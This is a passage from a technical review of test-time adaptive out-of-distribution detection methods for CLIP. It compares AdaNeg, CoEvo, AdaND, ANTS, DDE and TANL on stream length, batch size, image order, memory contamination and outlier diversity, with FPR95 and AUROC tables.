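This failure may affect CoEvo, which takes its automatic threshold from AdaND. Tang and colleagues do not describe injecting noise images. On a stream without outliers, CoEvo would probably classify some ID photographs as OOD and add to its negative list the five dictionary words closest to each. TANL uses the same kind of threshold, although it fills its OOD queue with noise vectors before testing. Neither method has a published result for a stream without outliers. AdaGap would in principle handle the extreme case better, because it stops storing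 images as OOD when r reaches 1.

Zhu and colleagues report 71.14% ID accuracy for DDE on a clean stream, against a baseline of 66.62%. That baseline is close to CLIP's accuracy when it rejects nothing, whereas Cao and colleagues measured 47.68% for CLIP with the automatic threshold. The two tests therefore probably measure different things, and the DDE figure may leave out ID images that the detector wrongly rejects.

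Both groups also varied the share of outliers. On SUN, DDE's harmonic mean fell only from 78.00% to 76.87% as that share rose from 10% to 70%. AdaND also performed well at shares from 0% to 75%, while most competing methods got worse as outliers became more common. Apart from the stream with no outliers, these tests did not include shares as low as those that caused trouble for AdaNeg.

### Stream length and single-image batches

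Zhang and Zhang tested streams of 90 to 90,000 images, with five ImageNet images for every four SUN images, and so did Tang and colleagues. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Method | Tested by | 90 | 900 | 9,000 | 45,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | Zhang and Zhang | 14.00 | 20.44 | 20.71 | 20.51 | 20.53 |
| AdaNeg | Zhang and Zhang | 6.00 | 10.12 | 9.78 | 9.66 | 9.50 |
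| NegLabel | Tang and colleagues | 24.00 | 17.00 | 22.30 | 21.45 | 21.61 |
| AdaNeg | Tang and colleagues | 10.00 | 12.00 | 8.82 | 10.53 | 10.06 |
| CoEvo | Tang and colleagues | 4.00 | 5.80 | 6.44 | 4.99 | 4.62 |

The adaptive methods get most of their gain within a few hundred images. NegLabel's FPR95 for 90 images was 14.00% in one paper and 24.00% in the other, so results for streams this short are mostly noise. Zhang and Zhang argue that such a short stream is an easier task because it has fewer images than ImageNet has classes, but NegLabel compares every image with all 1,000 class names regardless of the stream's length.

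All the figures for 90 images are even numbers, as percentages of 50 ID images would be. Percentages of 40 OOD images would be multiples of 2.5. This supports the suspicion that both papers counted rejected ID images. Mixing this convention with one that counts OOD images may explain some of the disagreements between published baselines.

The streams are short but contain many outliers from one source. SUN has 50 classes, so a 900-image stream includes about eight images of each. A stream of the same length with only nine outliers would be a much harder test of how quickly a method adapts.

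The first images in a stream gain little from adaptation because AdaNeg stores a confidently classified image before computing its image-based score, and so compares the image partly with itself. If the first image is a foxhound that NegLabel scores 0.9997, AdaNeg stores it as a beagle, matches it almost perfectly with the beagle proxy and adds almost the full 0.1 to its score, repeating NegLabel's mistake.

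Batch size matters because a method that updates its memory with a whole batch can score an image using others that arrive later in the same batch. AdaND's main results come from batches of one. It returns a result for each image immediately and updates its linear layer after every 128 images. TANL can also run on single images. AdaNeg, CoEvo and DDE use larger batches in their published speed tests or default settings and have no reported results at a batch size of one.

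### The order of the images

Zhang and Zhang shuffled the test images in three ways and got nearly identical AUROCs of 96.65%, 96.69% and 96.64%. Cao and colleagues shuffled their streams with five random seeds, and AdaND stayed ahead each time. They used only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID to save computation.

Randomly shuffling the test images is a weak test of order, because it spreads the outliers evenly through the stream and the memory fills in much the same way each time. In practice, images often arrive in clusters, such as an hour of fog or a hundred pictures of the same unfamiliar animal. Balachandran's streams with rare, clustered outliers, in which some caches filled up with ID images, were closer to these conditions.

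*ANTS* runs a more demanding test by switching between NINCO and Textures, and the change from Textures to NINCO should be the harder one. If the method kept every earlier image, textures would still fill the low-scoring half it learns from, and its sentences would keep describing patterns after the images changed to unfamiliar animals. *ANTS* does well in both orders, which suggests either that it relies mostly on recent images or that outdated descriptions do little harm. AdaNeg and CoEvo have no comparable test of a switch without a restart.

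### Deliberately wrong images in the memory

Far-OOD AUROC for ANTS fell slowly as ID images replaced a larger share of its mined images.

| Share of ID images among the mined images | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-OOD AUROC | 96.10 | 95.94 | 95.80 | 94.10 | 93.56 |

Even at 90%, the AUROC is slightly above the 93.30% that *ANTS* lists for NegLabel on far-OOD data, plausibly because the sentences generated from the remaining tenth of the images still describe the outliers. The prompt also forbids naming the predicted ID class, so a sentence about a beagle may mention only a dog on grass.

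AUROC probably understates the harm. Sentences about ID photographs lower the scores of similar ID images, and the lowest ID scores determine FPR95. In the ANTS ablation, far-OOD FPR95 was more than twice as high when the sentences were written without first mining probable outliers. That version lacked the look-alike labels and the adaptive weight, so the two tests are not directly comparable. There is no near-OOD result for the contaminated images.

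Errors do more damage when a method retrains the network. Cao and colleagues studied Tent, which adjusts some layers of the image encoder during testing to make its predictions more confident. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, Tent rejected 96.99% of the outliers when it learned only from true ID images, but 52.90% when it learned from images that MCM had accepted. Outliers often changed the network about ten times as strongly as ID images did, so a few early mistakes made later images harder to sort, which let in more outliers.

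AdaNeg, CoEvo, ANTS and DDE leave CLIP unchanged, so a misfiled image can distort the proxies but not the embeddings of later images. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that CoEvo's update rule may work poorly in very noisy or adversarial streams. They did not test attacks that use images chosen to fill the memory with wrong examples.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD images in the same stream

A stream that mixes near- and far-OOD images should be difficult for methods that learn mainly from low-scoring images, because most of the images they learn from would be far-OOD. AdaNeg may be less affected than ANTS or TANL, since it has separate slots for each of its 10,000 negative labels, and textures and unlisted dog breeds would mostly fill different slots. No one has published a test of AdaNeg, CoEvo or ANTS on such a stream.

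Zhu and colleagues report a test with "heterogeneous" outliers, in which DDE had a harmonic mean of 74.89%, AdaND 66.25% and frozen CLIP 63.23%. They do not say which images the test stream contained, so it is unclear whether it mixed near-OOD and far-OOD data.

OpenImage-O offers indirect evidence on varied outliers, because its Flickr photographs have little in common. The table compares it with SUN, a dataset of scenes. The figures are FPR95 in percent and come from several papers, so small differences mean little.

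| Method | Learns from the test stream | SUN | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | no | 20.53 | 28.62 |
| NegRefine | no | 22.93 | 23.85 |
| AdaNeg | yes | 9.50 | 29.81 |
| ANTS | yes | 5.43 | 28.89 |
| DDE | yes | 3.45 | 31.84 |
| TANL | yes | 3.53 | 39.95 |

All four adaptive methods are far better than NegLabel on SUN, but none beats it on OpenImage-O. NegRefine does better on OpenImage-O with a fixed list of words, so the images there are not simply too hard for CLIP. The difference between the two datasets is what one would expect if adaptation works mainly by learning what the outliers in a stream share.
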